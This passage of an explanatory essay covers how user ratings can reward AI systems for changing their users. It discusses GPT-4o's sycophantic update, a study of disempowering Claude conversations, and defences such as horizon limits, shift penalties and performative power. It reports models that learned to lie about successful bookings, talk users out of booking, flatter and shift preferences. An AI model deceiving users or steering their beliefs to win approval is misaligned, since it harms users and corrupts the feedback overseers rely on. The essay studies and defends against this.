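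In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating, as ChatGPT's default model. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The complaints about coldness would make sense if GPT-4o had changed users' standards. But users may have preferred warmth all along, and nobody randomly assigned them to use one model before judging the other.

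The April episode is clearer evidence that user scores affect which version gets released than that a version changes its users. A short test favoured a sycophantic version, and many people objected within days of its release. Those who objected may have differed from the people in the test, so the contrast doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

### Approval and disempowerment in Claude conversations

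Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar tension in real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They used a language model to flag conversations with *disempowerment potential*, in which a user might form false beliefs, hand over moral judgments, or let the AI make personal decisions, for example by sending a partner a message the AI wrote. The most common type of severe case, involving false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations they analysed.

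The researchers also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of disempowerment potential, moderate and severe cases received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so a tendency to give higher ratings when discussing relationships doesn't fully explain it.

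Ratings differed more when the transcript suggested that harm had actually happened. They were still above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. They were well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or accepted judgments that weren't their own, often because users expressed regret. This suggests that developers can use ratings to detect harm that users notice, but not false beliefs that users still hold.

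The study can't show that disempowering answers caused the higher ratings, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated other answers. The ratings come only from people who chose to press a button, and each rating applies to a whole conversation. A thumbs-up at the end of one session also isn't evidence that the user's standards have changed permanently.

Flagged conversations became more common over the year. People may have grown used to Claude and confided in it more, but the researchers couldn't separate this from changes in the models or in who left ratings. They examined conversations one at a time, so they couldn't tell whether anyone's standards changed from month to month.

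Developers often train a *preference model* to predict which answers people prefer, then use its predictions as a reward rather than users' own ratings. Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. They then kept the answer rated highest by a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Choosing from more answers didn't substantially change the share of disempowering replies, so the preference model neither reproduced nor corrected the tendency in users' ratings.

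### Shorter horizons

The simplest defence is to stop rewarding effects that take time to appear. In the opening example, the shorter verdicts would fail a two-week test but pass a twelve-week one. But developers also use longer tests to find out whether users tire of a product.

After the rollback, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This could help if flattery loses its appeal over time, as the warm manner of Kirk and colleagues' chatbots did over a month. If users come to expect flattery, weighting their long-term satisfaction would reward the system for changing them. A developer can measure long-term effects, as Google did by comparing people with different histories on the same system, without choosing the version with the highest long-term score.

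Short horizons also reduce performance and offer only partial protection. In the recommender simulation, the short-horizon system got 24% less engagement than the long-horizon one and still shifted users' preferences. Williams and colleagues' models learned to deceive users within one or two exchanges.

### Penalties on induced shift

In the simulation, directly penalizing the long-horizon recommender for changing users nearly eliminated the shift it induced, but cut engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Some of the lost engagement had come from changing people's tastes, so a developer shouldn't count all of it as lost value.

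Choosing which changes to allow is harder. Both references can penalise users' learning, and Carroll and colleagues accept that their penalty will sometimes apply to harmless changes.

For a video feed, random recommendations can stand in for having no recommender. Random verdicts on rumours would be useless, so the developer of the claim-checking assistant would need a comparison group of people who don't use it. How well the penalty works would then depend on that group and on the questions used to measure its standards.

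Another option is to train the system as if its outputs didn't affect certain parts of a user's state, such as their beliefs or moods. This hides the incentive to change them, so the system can't plan to do so, but it can still change them by accident.

### Keeping a metric out of training

Developers can reserve one metric for evaluation so that training doesn't teach the system to exploit it. Williams and colleagues instead used another language model during training, to remove harmful conversations from the data. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was worse at catching. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved scores on standard tests but didn't much reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting.

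A metric kept out of training can still drift if its raters use the tool. Suppose the developer trains the assistant only on thumbs-up ratings, not on the monthly satisfaction question. This training favours short verdicts, and after months of reading them, users come to expect less. Their satisfaction on the monthly question then rises from 70 to 75. Withholding the question stops the assistant from exploiting its wording, but the assistant can still influence the people who answer it.

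The metric also stops being fully separate from the system's development once the developer uses it to choose releases. Suppose ten versions are equally good but have changed their users by different amounts, which moves their satisfaction scores up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest-scoring version will, on average, have gained about 3.1 points from changes in its users. By choosing that version, the developer selects for changing the people who answer the satisfaction question, even though no version was trained on it.

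Fresh raters and outcome anchors avoid this problem, but they cost more than asking current users.

### Independent measurement

People outside the product team have less reason to prefer a flattering result, but they need access. Carroll and colleagues note that monitoring a deployed recommender is hard without its owner's permission, which companies rarely give because the findings could damage their reputation. Sharma and McCain could study Claude's conversations partly because they worked at Anthropic. They published their classification prompts so that other companies could run the same analysis.

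Following one person's ratings and conversations for months could reveal changes in their standards that single conversations can't, but it would also put their privacy at risk, because the developer would have to keep more intimate data for longer. The developer can reduce this risk by asking volunteers for permission and storing their ratings of fixed verdicts instead of their private conversations.

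Independent evaluators also need the power to stop a release. In April 2025, OpenAI's expert testers noticed something wrong with an update, but the company released it on the strength of its A/B results. Giving testers a veto would delay some good updates because of false alarms, and this one case doesn't show how often testers' doubts are justified.

### Performative power as a warning sign

A developer can also measure how much room a system has to change people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's *performative power* as the largest average change it could cause in a group of people by changing its system:

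$$P=\sup_{f}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb E\big[d(z_i,z_i^{f})\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of people in the group, and $f$ ranges over the systems the firm could deploy. Person $i$'s current data is $z_i$, their data under system $f$ would be $z_i^{f}$, and $d$ is the distance between the two. The data could be ratings, viewing time or anything else the investigator wants to study.

Performative power limits how much a firm can gain by steering people instead of learning from them as they are. Let $\theta_0$ be the deployed model, $R(\theta_0,\theta)$ the loss of model $\theta$ on current data, and $L$ the most that the loss can change when the data move by one unit. Releasing $\theta$ moves the data by at most $P$ on average, so its performative risk differs from $R(\theta_0,\theta)$ by at most $LP$. If $\theta_{\mathrm{SL}}$ is the best model on current data and $\theta_{\mathrm{PO}}$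 is performatively optimal, then

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta_{\mathrm{SL}})\le R(\theta_0,\theta_{\mathrm{SL}})+LP\le R(\theta_0,\theta_{\mathrm{PO}})+LP\le\mathrm{PR}(\theta_{\mathrm{PO}})+2LP$$

Steering can therefore reduce the loss by at most $2LP$. When $P$ is close to zero, a developer loses almost nothing by ignoring it.

Any experiment that changes the system gives a minimum for $P$. In the earlier two-by-two experiment, a month with the new version lowered ratings of the unchanged old version by 6 points on average, so performative power over those ratings is at least 6 points. It could be higher even for this one change, because movements in opposite directions cancel out in an average. If half the users had raised their ratings by 4 points and half had lowered them by 16, the average rating would still fall by 6 points, but the average size of the change, ignoring direction, would be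 10.

No single experiment can show that $P$ is low, since a version that nobody tested might change people more. Hardt and colleagues also propose estimating a minimum for $P$ without an experiment, using existing evidence of how an item's position on a page affects what people consume. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that investigators can use the measure to anticipate what a platform could do or to assess what it has already done.

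In a simple theoretical model, Hardt and colleagues find that personalisation increases a firm's power, while competition and outside options reduce it. Two firms offering perfect substitutes can have none. An assistant that remembers its users may therefore deserve closer scrutiny than one they can easily replace. Competition offers less protection if every rival assistant changes users' standards in the same way.

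A developer can use a system's performative power to judge how far to trust its score. If one update can move users' ratings of an unchanged product by 6 points, changed users alone could account for a rise in the score from 70 to 75. High performative power isn't evidence of harm, since a good tutor also changes people.
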